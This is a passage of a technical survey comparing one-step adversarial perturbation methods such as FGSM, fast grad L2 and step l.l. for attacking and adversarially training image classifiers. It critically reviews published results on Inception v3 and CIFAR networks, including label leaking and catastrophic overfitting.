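In *Fast Gradient Non-sign Methods*, Cheng, Song and colleagues (2021) propose replacing the sign with this stretched step and clipping whatever exceeds the budget. They argue that the sign distorts the gradient's direction, and that even a clipped gradient usually stays closer to the original. In the example, the clipped step is closer to g, with a cosine of 0.97 compared with 0.85 for FGSM. But it gains only 6.56, while FGSM gains 8, the most possible within the L∞ budget. Cheng and colleagues apply their method in multi-step attacks, where it may well help because early steps are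 too short to need clipping and the gradient changes between steps. A one-step generator uses its whole budget at once, so the sign is the right choice for a linear loss.

### The same ε in a larger image

For an input with d entries, FGSM's perturbation is √d times as long as fast grad L2's, because FGSM moves every entry by ε. With four entries, it is twice as long.

Kurakin and colleagues used the image classifier Inception v3. The layer table in *Rethinking the Inception Architecture for Computer Vision* (Szegedy, Vanhoucke and colleagues, 2015) gives its input size as 299 × 299 × 3, or 268,203 numbers. FGSM changes each number by ε, so its perturbation has an L2 length of √268,203 × ε, or about 518ε. The fast grad L2 perturbation, as Kurakin and colleagues print it, has an L2 length of ε.

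Here ε is measured in grey levels, on the 0–255 scale. At ε = 16, FGSM changes every value by 16 levels. Fast grad L2 has a root-mean-square change of 16/518, or about 0.03 levels, and saving the perturbed image with whole-number grey levels would erase most of that. The root-mean-square change for fast grad L∞ is between these two and depends on the gradient. If the gradient's largest entry is 20 times its root-mean-square entry, the change is 16/20, or 0.8 levels.

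So comparing the three methods at the same ε mixes the effects of a step's direction and its size. A worked example in the survey by Zhang and Li (2018), *Adversarial Examples*, separates them. It uses a linear classifier with ten inputs, whose weights are all 1 or −1. Every entry of the gradient therefore has the same magnitude, so FGSM and fast grad L2 step in the same direction. With ε = 0.5, the sign step raises the score by 0.5 × 10, from −3 to 2, and the probability of the wrong class rises from 5% to 88%. Fast grad L2 with the same ε raises the score by only 0.5 × √10, to −1.42, and the attack fails because the probability reaches only 19%.

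Kurakin and colleagues found that networks trained on ImageNet with fast grad L2 or fast grad L∞ had poor robustness. But these networks may have trained on images that were almost clean, so the result is weak evidence against following the gradient's direction.

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues show that, to first order, training on half clean and half perturbed images adds a penalty of ε/2 times the dual norm of the gradient to the ordinary loss. The dual norm is the L1 norm for FGSM and the L2 norm for fast grad L2. If the entries of an Inception-sized gradient followed a normal distribution, FGSM's penalty would be about 413 times as large as fast grad L2's at the same ε. Lyu and colleagues preferred the L2 penalty because it treats all directions alike, but this matters little if the penalty is close to zero.

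Simon-Gabriel and colleagues suggest setting the budgets so that a typical pixel changes by a similar amount under each norm:

$$\varepsilon_p=\varepsilon_\infty\,d^{1/p}$$

For L2 and an Inception-sized image, this multiplies ε by 518, which makes the two perturbations equally long but not equivalent. Fast grad L2 then has at least as large a linear gain as FGSM, but some of its entries exceed the L∞ budget unless all the entries of the gradient have the same magnitude. Matching the L2 length therefore favours fast grad L2, whereas matching the largest change favours FGSM. Anyone comparing the two methods has to say which quantity they matched, and ideally report results for both.

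Lengthening the step can also make the linear approximation less accurate. For a smooth loss, a standard bound on the approximation error is L/2 times the squared length of the step, where L measures how fast the gradient can change. Making the fast grad L2 step about 518 times as long multiplies its linear gain by the same factor, but multiplies the error bound by about 268,000. This is a worst-case bound, and a real loss surface may be much flatter, but an approximation that is accurate for a tiny step may not be accurate for the long one.

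Comparing L∞ and L2 budgets by their numerical values can also mislead on small images. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (Mehouachi and Jabari, 2025) starts from the observation that one-step training on CIFAR-10 collapsed under an L∞ budget of 8/255 but remained stable under an L2 budget of 32/255. An FGSM perturbation at 8/255 has an L2 length of 1.74, about fourteen times the L2 budget of 0.125, even though 32/255 is four times as large a number as 8/255. The stability may have come from the smaller perturbations as much as from the norm.

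Lowering p towards 2 without raising ε weakens the perturbation as well as turning it towards the gradient. The best Lp step has an L2 length of at most ε times d^(1/2−1/p) when p is at least 2. For CIFAR-10, this limit is 7.4ε at p = 4, 43ε at p = 32 and 55ε for the sign step (p = ∞).

The number of inputs, d, also affects the gradient itself. Goodfellow and colleagues reasoned that a sign step's effect on a linear model grows in proportion to d if the average weight is fixed. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues point out that standard initialisation makes the weights smaller as d grows, roughly as 1/√d, so FGSM's gain grows as √d. Fast grad L2's gain at a fixed ε doesn't grow, because the gradient's L2 norm stays about the same. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues prove the √d growth for common architectures before training. In their experiments it persisted after training, though strong regularisation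 reduced it.

### The angle between a gradient and its sign

The cosine of the angle between g and its sign vector compares the two directions without regard to length:

$$\cos\theta=\frac{\|g\|_1}{\sqrt d\,\|g\|_2}$$

The cosine of the angle between g and its sign vector is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths. The sign vector has length √d if none of its d entries is zero. For (4, 2, 1, 1), the cosine is 8/(2 × 4.69), or 0.85, which gives an angle of about 31°. The cosine is 1 when every entry of g has the same magnitude, as in Zhang and Li's classifier, and about 0.80 when the entries are drawn from a normal distribution and d is large. It approaches its minimum, 1/√d, when one entry is much larger than all the others.

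A gradient is concentrated if a few entries account for most of its length. Mehouachi and Jabari measure this with the participation ratio, which physicists use to describe how widely an electron spreads over a material. The original version is the squared sum of the squares, divided by the sum of the fourth powers. They also define one that fits the sign step:

$$PR_1=\left(\frac{\|g\|_1}{\|g\|_2}\right)^2,\qquad \cos\theta=\sqrt{\frac{PR_1}{d}}$$

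PR₁ is roughly the number of entries with substantial magnitude. It equals d if all entries have the same magnitude and 1 if only one entry is non-zero. For the vector (4, 2, 1, 1), it is 64/22, or about 2.9 out of a possible 4. The original ratio gives a lower value, 1.8, because its fourth powers put more weight on the largest entry.

Suppose an Inception-sized gradient has 1,000 entries of size 100 and 267,203 of size 1. PR₁ is then about 13,100, or 5% of the dimension, and the angle between the gradient and its sign is 77°. The sign step still gives the largest linear gain under an L∞ budget, but 73% of that gain comes from the small entries, compared with under 3% for fast grad L2. If the linear approximation is worse for the small entries, FGSM loses far more of its predicted effect than fast grad L2 does.

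Mehouachi and Jabari suspect that this is how catastrophic overfitting starts. In a CIFAR-10 run, both participation ratios dropped sharply and the angle widened at the moment of collapse. This timing fits their explanation, but the collapse could also have changed the network in a way that concentrated its gradients. They use the participation ratio to choose p during training.

They also prove that adding uniform noise to a gradient will probably raise PR₁ if the noise overwhelms enough of the small entries, and they offer this as a reason noise helps in one-step training. The proof supports that explanation only loosely, because a random start adds noise to the image, and the resulting change in the gradient depends on the network. A higher PR₁ also means only that the noisy gradient is closer to its own sign, so the step could still be further from the clean gradient than before.

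The ratio PR₁/d also appears in work on training algorithms, where the steps change a network's weights and the ratio is called density. *signSGD* (2018) introduced it to compare sign steps with ordinary gradient steps, and *Sign-Based Optimizers Are Effective Under Heavy-Tailed Noise* (2026) still uses it. In *The Geometry of Sign Gradient Descent*, Balles, Pedregosa and Le Roux (2020) show why density alone can't determine which step is better. The progress they can guarantee for one step is the squared dual norm of the gradient divided by 2L, with L measured in the matching norm. A sign step has the larger dual norm, but its L is usually larger too. They find that sign steps do best when the curvature lies mostly along single coordinates and is much stronger in a few directions than on average. Their results are for weights and don't show whether an image classifier's loss has this shape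 with respect to its pixels.

### Raw gradients and zero gradients

Some methods skip the normalisation. *Adversarial Diversity and Hard Positive Generation* (2016) replaces the sign with a scaled raw gradient, a method it calls fast gradient value. This keeps the differences in magnitude between pixels, whereas FGSM perturbed almost the whole image, including the background. *Parseval Networks* (2017) prints the step for an L2 budget as ε times the gradient, without dividing by its norm. The printed formula gives the best L2 step only if the gradient has length 1.

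The omission matters because a raw step, unlike a sign step or a normalised one, shrinks with the gradient as the network becomes confident. With one multiplier for all images, the step barely changes images that the network classifies correctly with confidence, and may far exceed the budget on images it gets badly wrong. Choosing a separate multiplier for each image removes the problem, but this amounts to normalising the gradient.

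Projecting a step back into the budget can also normalise the gradient. Multiplying (4, 2, 1, 1) by 100 and clipping each entry at 1 gives the sign step, while rescaling the multiplied vector to length 1 gives fast grad L2. The 2019 paper on operator norms proves that this holds in the limit of very large steps from any starting point.

If the gradient is zero, FGSM leaves the image unchanged, but the fast grad formulas divide zero by zero. Software can avoid the error by adding a tiny constant to the denominator, which makes the perturbation zero as well. No single step is best in this case, because every perturbation has a linear gain of zero.

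If only some gradient entries are zero, FGSM leaves those pixels unchanged, though moving them in either direction would not affect the linear gain. For g = (4, 2, 0, 0), the perturbations (1, 1, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 1, −1) both give a linear gain of 6. FGSM produces the first, whose L2 length is √2 rather than √d = 2, so the cosine formula needs the number of non-zero entries in place of d.

### How the sign treats tiny entries

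The sign step moves a pixel by the full ε if its gradient entry is almost zero, but not at all if the entry is exactly zero. *Sampling-based Fast Gradient Rescaling Method for Highly Transferable Adversarial Attacks* (2023) gives the example of a gradient (0.8, 10⁻⁸), whose sign is (1, 1). The second pixel moves as far as the first although it adds practically nothing to the linear gain. If the second entry changes to −10⁻⁸, the sign step becomes (1, −1), which is perpendicular to the original. Fast grad L2 hardly changes, because it moves the second pixel by about a hundred-millionth of ε in either case.

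The intermediate Lp steps are continuous at zero, but they can be very steep there. The second pixel's gradient entry is 80 million times smaller than the first's, yet the second pixel moves 0.2% as far as the first at p = 4 and 56% as far at p = 32. In practice, a step with a large finite p is therefore nearly as sensitive to gradient changes near zero as the sign step.

If the loss were truly linear, choosing the wrong sign for a tiny gradient entry would barely change it. With a nonlinear loss, the pixel's effect may grow or reverse as the perturbation moves it by the full ε.

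In *ZeroGrad*, Golgooni, Saberi and colleagues (2021) attribute catastrophic overfitting to tiny gradient entries and set the smallest ones to zero before taking the sign. If a share r of the d entries has magnitude at most t, zeroing them reduces the step's linear gain by at most εdrt. With ε = 1, zeroing the two smallest entries of (4, 2, 1, 1) reduces the gain from 8 to 6, a loss equal to the bound of 1 × 4 × 0.5 × 1 = 2.

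They argue that the derivative of the sign function is infinite at zero, so the weights must change by a huge amount when a gradient entry crosses zero. That can't be literally right, because ordinary one-step training holds the perturbation fixed while it updates the weights, and the gradient it uses stays finite. A weaker version is plausible, in which many tiny entries change sign between epochs and the network is suddenly trained on different perturbations of the same images.

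On CIFAR-10, Golgooni and colleagues found that the perturbations of the same batch of images changed abruptly between consecutive epochs, just as the network collapsed. The jump disappeared when they zeroed the smallest 35% of gradient entries. This is better evidence that zeroing stabilises the perturbations than that tiny entries start the collapse, because losing robustness would probably change the large entries too.

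## The 2016 ImageNet training comparison

Finding out which perturbations make a network robust requires training networks on them. Kurakin and colleagues ran the first large comparison in 2016. They trained Inception v3 on ImageNet with each of the seven gradient-based generators in turn and, as controls, with two kinds of random noise. They recommended training on step l.l. or step rnd. Tramèr and colleagues used step l.l. for their own ImageNet networks the following year.

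### The training recipe

Fifty machines trained each network together, with 32 images per machine at every step. The training program replaced 16 of each 32 images with perturbed versions, computed from the network's current weights, and left the other 16 clean. The loss gave a perturbed image 0.3 times the weight of a clean one:

$$\text{Loss}=\frac{1}{16+0.3\times 16}\Big(\sum_{\text{clean}}L+0.3\sum_{\text{perturbed}}L\Big)$$

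Perturbed images therefore had 4.8/20.8, or about 23%, of the total weight. In the earlier MNIST experiments of Goodfellow and colleagues, they had half.

When Kurakin and colleagues trained with a single value of ε, the network became robust only to that value. They therefore drew ε separately for each image, from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 8, restricted to the range from 0 to 16 grey levels. The average draw is about 5.8, and only 28% of draws exceed 8, so a test at ε = 16 uses the top of the training range, where few training examples fell.

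The researchers trained on clean images only for the first 10,000 steps, which let them start many experiments from the same partly trained network. They compared the generators after 90,000 steps, while their main experiments ran for about 150,000. Tramèr and colleagues count 150,000 steps as 187 epochs, so 90,000 steps is about 112 epochs.

### Accuracy after training with each generator

The table gives each network's accuracy on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images, first clean and then under a one-step attack at four perturbation limits. A prediction counts as correct only if the network's highest-scoring class is the true class.

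| Perturbed training images | Test attack | Clean | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | FGSM | 76.8% | 40.7% | 39.0% | 37.9% | 36.7% |
| FGSM | FGSM | 74.9% | 79.3% | 82.8% | 85.3% | 83.2% |
| FGSM-pred | FGSM | 76.4% | 43.2% | 42.0% | 40.9% | 40.0% |
| Fast entropy | FGSM | 76.4% | 62.8% | 61.7% | 59.5% | 54.8% |
| Step rnd. | FGSM | 76.4% | 73.0% | 75.4% | 76.5% | 72.5% |
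| Step l.l. | FGSM | 76.3% | 72.9% | 75.1% | 76.2% | 72.2% |
| Fast grad L2 | Step l.l. | 76.8% | 44.0% | 33.2% | 26.4% | 22.5% |
| Fast grad L∞ | Step l.l. | 75.6% | 52.2% | 39.7% | 30.9% | 25.0% |
| Sign of random noise | FGSM | 76.5% | 38.8% | 36.6% | 35.0% | 32.7% |
| Random normal noise | FGSM | 76.6% | 38.3% | 36.0% | 34.4% | 31.8% |

The noise controls are a check on the sign steps. The sign-of-noise perturbation moves every number in the image by exactly ε, as FGSM does, but in a random direction. The other control draws each change from a normal distribution with standard deviation ε/2, cut off at ±ε. The networks trained with these two controls did slightly worse under FGSM than the network trained only on clean images. Training on changes of this size is therefore not enough to gain accuracy under FGSM, and the large gains in other rows must come from the direction of the perturbation.

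Kurakin and colleagues calculated 95% confidence intervals of about ±0.4 percentage points from the number of test images. These intervals account for the choice of test images but not for differences between training runs, and the table has only one result per generator. Elsewhere in the paper, they report step l.l. training three times with what look like the same settings. Accuracy on step l.l. images at ε = 8 is 74.5%, 75.5% and 76.1%, which gives a rough idea of how much training runs differ. The gap of 0.3 points between step rnd. and step l.l. in the table is therefore too small to show that either generator is better.

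The results of one-step training can vary much more than this. *FastAT Benchmark* trains each method with three random seeds. On CIFAR-10, networks trained on FGSM with a random start averaged 43.1% AutoAttack accuracy with a standard deviation of 5.3 points, and the standard deviation for one of the newer one-step methods was 25.3 points. A single run could therefore make a method look good or bad by chance.

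### Label leaking

The network that trained on FGSM images was more accurate on attacked images than on clean ones. Kurakin and colleagues called this label leaking. They think it happens because a one-step method that uses the true label changes the image in a simple, predictable way, and the network can learn to work out the label from that change.

They examined the effect in a separate pair of networks, trained for 150,000 steps at half the usual learning rate, and tested each network with the generator used in its training.

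| Training and test | Clean | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 76.6% | 86.2% | 87.6% | 88.7% | 87.0% |
| Step l.l. | 77.3% | 72.8% | 73.1% | 73.4% | 72.0% |

Robustness can't explain the FGSM row. A perfectly robust network would make the same predictions on clean and perturbed images, including the same mistakes. But at ε = 16, this network classified 87.0% of the perturbed images correctly and 76.6% of the clean ones, so the perturbation corrected its predictions on at least 10.4% of all images, or 44% of those it got wrong when clean. The perturbation was meant to make the images harder to classify, and the obvious source of the information that helped the network is the true label used to compute it.

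The step l.l. network is 4 to 5 points less accurate on perturbed images than on clean ones, so it shows no such excess. Kurakin and colleagues also found some leaking with other one-step methods that use the true label, though less than with FGSM, and none with multi-step attacks. They suggest that multi-step perturbations are too varied for the network to recognise.

Later researchers disputed the role of true labels. Na and colleagues saw the same excess without using true labels to make the perturbations, and *Bilateral Adversarial Training* (2018) reported it on FGSM images for networks trained on least-likely-class steps. The main comparison may also show a slight excess. The step rnd. network scored 76.5% under FGSM at ε = 8 and 76.4% on clean images. The difference is well within the noise, but an attack of that size should have lowered accuracy somewhat.

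A network can also leak labels while its accuracy under attack stays well below its clean accuracy. Kurakin and colleagues found that the MNIST classifier of Goodfellow and colleagues leaked 79 labels on the 10,000 test images at ε = 0.3, the budget with the most leaking. They considered this small compared with the number of errors the perturbations caused, which is fair, because FGSM at ε = 0.25 had made that kind of network misclassify 17.9% of images.

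Label leaking looks larger next to the number of mistakes on clean images, because networks of that kind misclassified only about 80 clean test images. If a leaked label means an image that went from wrong to right, the perturbation corrected nearly all of those mistakes. Comparing the two overall accuracies would have missed this, so counting the images that go from wrong to right is a better check.

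*Gray-box Adversarial Training* (2018) uses the term differently, to mean accuracy that is higher at large perturbations than at small ones. By that definition the step l.l. network leaks too, because its accuracy rises from 72.8% at ε = 2 to 73.4% at ε = 8. Such a rise can have other causes. For example, the gradient may point in a poor direction for the attack, so that a larger step along it doesn't lower accuracy further.

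### Why they recommended target-class steps

Kurakin and colleagues wanted a generator that gave good accuracy on both clean and perturbed images. Training with FGSM gave the highest accuracy under attack, but they discounted this result because of label leaking, and the network also lost 1.9 points on clean images. The networks trained with step rnd. and step l.l., neither of which uses the true label, lost about half a point on clean images and kept more than 72% accuracy under FGSM at every budget. Their scores under FGSM are better evidence than those of a network tested on its own training attack, because they were trained on a different generator.

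The final experiments used step l.l. After full training, the adversarially trained network scored between 73.5% and 74.5% on step l.l. images at all four budgets, while a network with standard training scored between 27% and 31%. Adversarial training lowered clean accuracy from 78.4% to 77.6%. A deeper version with two more Inception blocks, the groups of layers from which the network is built, scored 78.1% on clean images and between 74.4% and 75.7% on perturbed ones. Doubling the number of filters in each layer brought accuracy on one-step images close to clean accuracy. The paper concludes that larger networks benefit more from adversarial training.

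The comparison gives more reason to distrust FGSM than to prefer step l.l. Label leaking makes the FGSM network's score uninterpretable, but a network can leak labels and still have become more robust. Finding out whether this one had would have required testing it with an attack that doesn't use the true label. Kurakin and colleagues recommend such attacks for evaluation, yet they tested the networks in eight of the ten rows with FGSM.

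### A fairer baseline for the fast grad methods

Kurakin and colleagues used step l.l. to test the two fast grad networks but used FGSM to test the network with no adversarial training, so the results are not directly comparable. The fast grad networks did worse at ε = 8 and ε = 16, but step l.l. appears to be the harsher attack on an undefended Inception v3. The paper's main experiment includes a baseline tested with step l.l., although that baseline trained for longer.

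| Network, tested with step l.l. | Training steps | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | About 150,000 | 30.8% | 27.2% | 27.2% | 29.5% |
| Fast grad L2 | 90,000 | 44.0% | 33.2% | 26.4% | 22.5% |
| Fast grad L∞ | 90,000 | 52.2% | 39.7% | 30.9% | 25.0% |
| Step l.l. | About 150,000 | 73.5% | 74.0% | 74.5% | 73.9% |

Against this baseline, fast grad L∞ gains 21 points at ε = 2 and 4 points at ε = 8. Fast grad L2 gains 13 points at ε = 2 and makes almost no difference at ε = 8. Both lose accuracy at ε = 16. So both generators seem to have given some protection against small perturbations, which is not apparent from the original table.

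The difference in training length probably exaggerates these gains. Kurakin and colleagues say that FGSM generally leaves 31% to 37% accuracy on ImageNet for ε from 2 to 32. Their baseline, trained for 90,000 steps, kept 37% to 41%, so shorter training may leave a network a few points more accurate under attack. That would not explain all of the gains at ε = 2, but it could explain all of fast grad L∞'s gain at ε = 8.

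Both fast grad networks were still far behind the step l.l. network. However, the researchers didn't match the perturbation budgets across norms, so the fast grad L2 perturbations were about 518 times shorter than the sign steps. At the average training ε of 5.8, the L2 perturbations changed a typical pixel value by about 0.01 grey levels. It is surprising that training on such images helped at all. Tiny steps along the gradient may have a disproportionate effect, or the code may have normalised the gradient differently from the printed formula.

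### The weak result for FGSM-pred

Kurakin and colleagues write that training on any of the one-step methods increased robustness to all the one-step attacks they tried. The FGSM-pred row is hard to reconcile with this claim. At ε = 2, the network trained on FGSM-pred scored 43.2%, compared with 40.7% for the network with no adversarial training, and the gain was about 3 points at the other budgets. The noise controls, which should have made little difference, lowered accuracy by 2 to 5 points, so a gain of 3 points could easily be chance. The paper supports the broader claim with plots for only one network, which was trained on step l.l.

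The result is also odd because FGSM-pred and FGSM would produce identical perturbations on about three-quarters of test images for a network with 76% clean accuracy. Yet the two networks scored 40.0% and 83.2% at ε = 16.

Label leaking probably explains part of this gap, since FGSM-pred adds no information that would help the network correct its mistakes. But leaking can't explain the whole gap, because step l.l. doesn't use the true label either, and its network scored 72.2%.

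A second possibility, which is also an inference, is that FGSM-pred produced too few difficult training images, since it often makes misclassified images easier.

Very confident predictions may have caused a similar problem. Standard training of Inception v3 uses label smoothing, which sets the target probability for the true class below 1, usually at about 0.9, and shares the rest among the other classes. The smoothed loss is lowest when the network gives the true class about that probability. If the network already gives it 0.97, raising the loss means making the network even more confident. Kurakin and colleagues define FGSM using their training loss, so their perturbations may have had this flaw. FGSM-pred would then have made images harder only when the network was right but not very confident.

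This would fit the order of the results. Fast entropy always pushes a confident prediction towards lower confidence, and its network scored between 55% and 63%. Step l.l. pushes strongly away from the predicted class however confident the network is, and its network did better still. FGSM would have the same flaw as FGSM-pred, but label leaking could have raised its score anyway. Kurakin and colleagues tried turning off label smoothing, dropout or both, which raised accuracy on perturbed images by only 1 to 1.5 points. But if those networks trained on step l.l., as most in the paper did, the flaw wouldn't have shown up. A coding error or an unlucky run is also possible. Repeating the FGSM-pred run with an unsmoothed loss would help separate these explanations.

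### Multi-step attacks on the step l.l. network

Kurakin and colleagues also attacked their step l.l. network with the iterative least-likely attack ("iter. l.l."), which repeats step l.l., and the basic iterative attack, which repeats FGSM. Both attacks change each pixel value by 1 grey level per step and keep the total change within ε. They take 20 steps at ε = 16.

| Attack | Training | Clean | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
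|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative least-likely | Step l.l. | 77.4% | 29.1% | 7.5% | 3.0% | 1.5% |
| Iterative least-likely | Standard | 78.3% | 23.3% | 5.5% | 1.8% | 0.7% |
| Basic iterative | Step l.l. | 77.4% | 30.0% | 25.2% | 23.5% | 23.2% |
| Basic iterative | Standard | 78.3% | 31.4% | 28.1% | 26.4% | 25.9% |

At ε = 16, the network that scored about 74% on one-step images scored 1.5% under the iterative least-likely attack. Step l.l. training raised accuracy under that attack by 6 points at ε = 2 and by almost nothing at larger ε. Under the basic iterative attack, the network was slightly less accurate than one with no adversarial training.

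Strangely, the basic attack left an undefended network with 25.9% accuracy after 20 steps. The true class was among the network's five most likely classes for only 28.8% of images, so the attack nearly always either pushed it out of the top five or left it in first place. Label smoothing could explain this as well. On images where the network starts out very confident, every step would make it more confident, and the attack would fail. If so, the FGSM scores in the main comparison are also too high for some networks, by an amount that depends on each network's confidence.

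The one-step scores are implausible as measures of robustness when compared with current results. *VanillaBench* (2026) reports accuracies of 26% to 64% for robust ImageNet models under AutoAttack at ε = 4/255. The step l.l. network scored 73.9% at four times that ε, which would make it far more robust than any of those models if the score measured robustness.

Kurakin and colleagues also trained on multi-step perturbations but gained no robustness, and suggested that robustness might require much larger networks. In *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018) trained Inception v3 on a mix of clean images and PGD examples with a random start. Its accuracy under the worst of a set of targeted attacks was still only 3.9%, compared with 1.5% for the 2016 network.

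Mixing clean and perturbed images in the same batch was probably part of the problem. Inception v3 uses batch normalisation, which rescales the network's internal values by their average and spread over the batch. Kurakin and colleagues had thought it important for each batch to contain both kinds of image. In *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale*, Xie and Yuille (2019) tested mixed batches with a different network, ResNet-152, trained on 30-step attacks towards random classes. Its accuracy under a 2,000-step attack at ε = 16 was 20.9% when it was trained on equal numbers of clean and perturbed images, and 39.2% when it was trained on perturbed images alone. Training on both kinds but normalising them separately gave 38.3%, which is good evidence that the shared normalisation caused the lower accuracy.

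The 2016 paper includes a similar trial that used step l.l. for both training and testing. Accuracy at ε = 16 was 75.4% when half the images in each batch were perturbed and 75.8% when all were, so Kurakin and colleagues saw little reason to drop the clean images. Xie and Yuille trained on a much stronger attack, so removing clean images might not have helped one-step training. But nearly every score was around 75%, so a one-step test could hardly have detected an improvement in robustness to stronger attacks.

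The same weakness affects the ranking of the generators. Kurakin and colleagues report multi-step results only for standard training and step l.l. training. If the other sign-step networks had also fallen to 1 or 2% under multi-step attack at ε = 16, the differences between them in the main table would show only which network handles one-step attacks best, not which is most robust. Running the iterative least-likely attack on all ten networks would have settled this and taken far less computation than training them.

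## Later training comparisons of true-label and target-class steps

Tramèr and colleagues concluded from the ImageNet comparison that step l.l. was the most effective one-step method for adversarial training. Later researchers reached different conclusions on smaller images. In 2018, Vivek, Mopuri and Babu returned to FGSM because it was the stronger attack. In a 2019 conference paper, Wang and Zhang instead targeted the wrong class to which the network gave the highest probability. They also ran multi-step attacks on every network they compared, which the ImageNet study had not done.

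### Attacks from saved checkpoints

In *Gray-box Adversarial Training*, Vivek, Mopuri and Babu address the problem that one-step training can teach a network to produce weak perturbations. The same network may have produced stronger ones earlier in training, so they saved its weights after every epoch and attacked the finished network with perturbations generated from these saved versions, called checkpoints.

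Their main experiments used WideResNet-28-10, a 28-layer network, on CIFAR-100, which is like CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes. They trained the network for 100 epochs and tested the version with the lowest validation loss. They used each checkpoint to make one-step perturbations of the test images, then had the tested network classify the perturbed images. The worst-case accuracy at a given ε is the tested network's lowest accuracy against any single checkpoint.

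The FGSM-trained network did worst on perturbations from its early checkpoints, a weakness that testing it only on its own final perturbations would have missed. Its worst-case accuracy on CIFAR-100 was 44.0% at 8/255 and 18.6% at 16/255, compared with 7.1% and 4.8% for a network with ordinary training.

"Worst-case" is still too strong a name, because every attack is a single step and the measure takes one checkpoint at a time. An image classified correctly under the most damaging checkpoint's attack can still be misclassified under another's. Vivek and colleagues also proposed a defence that trains on perturbations from saved checkpoints as well as the current network, and its worst-case accuracy on CIFAR-100 was 65.4% at 8/255 and 67.4% at 16/255. True robust accuracy can't rise with the budget, because the larger budget includes every perturbation in the smaller one. The two CIFAR-100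 defences that Croce and Hein tested with AutoAttack in 2020 had robust accuracies of only 28.4% and 19.0% at 8/255. A high worst-case accuracy is therefore weak evidence of robustness, although a low one does reveal a problem.

### Attack strength as a reason to train on FGSM

To choose a generator, Vivek and colleagues trained three CIFAR-100 networks, one each with FGSM, step l.l. and step rnd. They attacked each network with all three generators, from every checkpoint. FGSM lowered accuracy the most on all three, and also on a network with ordinary training. The order was the same on CIFAR-10 and MNIST. They argued that a network has to train on strong attacks to become robust, and used FGSM from then on.

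This evidence is about which attack to use for testing. Choosing a training method requires comparing the three trained networks under the same attack. The paper's plots include those combinations, but the stated reason for choosing FGSM is its strength as an attack, and the table of worst-case accuracies omits step l.l. and step rnd. training.

The min-max formulation supports their argument only if the generator stays strong as the weights change, but the checkpoint test shows that FGSM perturbations weaken as the network trains on them.

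In *Bilateral Adversarial Training*, Wang and Zhang tested whether a stronger training attack makes a network more robust. They trained two CIFAR-10 networks with PGD, both with a random start and a budget of 8 on the 0–255 scale. One used seven steps of size 2, the setting of Mądry and colleagues, and the other used a weaker attack with two steps of size 8. Each column of the table gives their accuracies on a different test.

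| Training attack | Clean | FGSM | 2-step PGD | 7-step PGD | 20-step PGD | 100-step PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 steps of size 2 | 88.0% | 57.0% | 53.0% | 51.2% | 47.6% | 47.2% |
| 2 steps of size 8 | 88.2% | 56.9% | 53.2% | 50.5% | 46.7% | 46.2% |

The 2-step network is only 1 point behind under the 100-step attack. *Boosting Fast Adversarial Training with Learnable Adversarial Initialization* (2021) reports a 2-step network that kept 44.5% accuracy under AutoAttack, which suggests that this kind of robustness doesn't appear only when testing with PGD. Croce and Hein measured 44.0% for the published 7-step network of Mądry and colleagues, although the training recipes differ.

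So past a certain point, extra attack strength adds little, though reaching that point may take more than one step. A second step uses a new gradient, computed after the first step has changed the image, so it can correct the first step where the loss surface curves.

### Aiming at the most confusing class

Wang and Zhang wanted a one-step generator that was as strong as FGSM but less prone to label leaking and gradient masking. Their generator targets the wrong class with the highest predicted probability, which they call the most confusing class. It lowers the loss on this class, just as step l.l. lowers the loss on the least likely class.

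The target is the second most probable class if the network classifies the image correctly, and the predicted class if it doesn't, in which case the step makes the mistake worse. In the earlier three-class example with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, when class 1 is true, the step is the same as step rnd. with class 2 drawn. When class 2 is true, the target is class 1 and the weights are (0.3, −0.2, −0.1), the exact reverse of FGSM-pred. In the toy network where the inputs are the logits, a step of 0.1 lowers the true class's probability from 0.20 to 0.173, nearly as far as FGSM does.

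The generator needs the true label to exclude that class as a target, so it doesn't avoid label leaking the way step l.l. was meant to, by leaving the label out.

Wang and Zhang trained six WideResNet-28-10 networks on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8, using each of three kinds of step with and without a random start. The FGSM test in the table has no random start, and the 7-step test has one.

| Training step | Random start in training | Clean | FGSM | 7-step PGD |
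|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | No | 55.2% | 99.1% | 0.0% |
| Step l.l. | No | 92.6% | 97.9% | 0.0% |
| Most confusing class | No | 86.4% | 70.7% | 40.3% |
| FGSM | Yes | 89.8% | 55.8% | 48.0% |
| Step l.l. | Yes | 91.4% | 46.6% | 36.0% |
| Most confusing class | Yes | 89.9% | 62.6% | 48.4% |

The networks trained with FGSM and with step l.l., both without a random start, failed completely against the 7-step attack. The FGSM network was far more accurate on perturbed images than on clean ones. It had been trained only on perturbed images and seems to have come to rely on the perturbation. The step l.l. network was also more accurate under FGSM than on clean images.

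Training without a random start gave 0% accuracy with FGSM and 40.3% with the most-confusing-class step. Attack strength does not easily explain the difference, because the two steps were about equally strong. When Wang and Zhang tried both on the three networks with random starts, the resulting accuracies differed by less than 3 points.

Repeat runs are needed to show whether that difference is a reliable advantage. The table seems to report one run per entry, and catastrophic overfitting can occur in one run but not in another with the same settings.

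With a random start, the advantage almost disappears. FGSM and the most-confusing-class step are 0.4 points apart under the 7-step attack and 0.5 points apart under a 20-step attack (42.9% and 43.4%). But Wang and Zhang note that some of the FGSM networks they trained with random starts still leaked labels, and that the table shows a good one. Aiming at the most confusing class might fail less often, which would matter to anyone who can do only one training run, but they don't give failure counts for the two methods.

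With a random start, the network trained with step l.l. is clearly behind, by 12 points under the 7-step attack. Step l.l. was also the weakest attack, leaving accuracy on the three random-start networks 17 to 24 points higher than FGSM did. Wang and Zhang suggest that a small change can rarely turn an image into a visually very different class. Training on such mild perturbations would also explain why the step l.l. network has the highest clean accuracy of the three. Attack strength therefore seems to matter when it is very low, although it can't explain why FGSM training collapsed and most-confusing-class training didn't.

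### Perturbed labels and the 63.7% result

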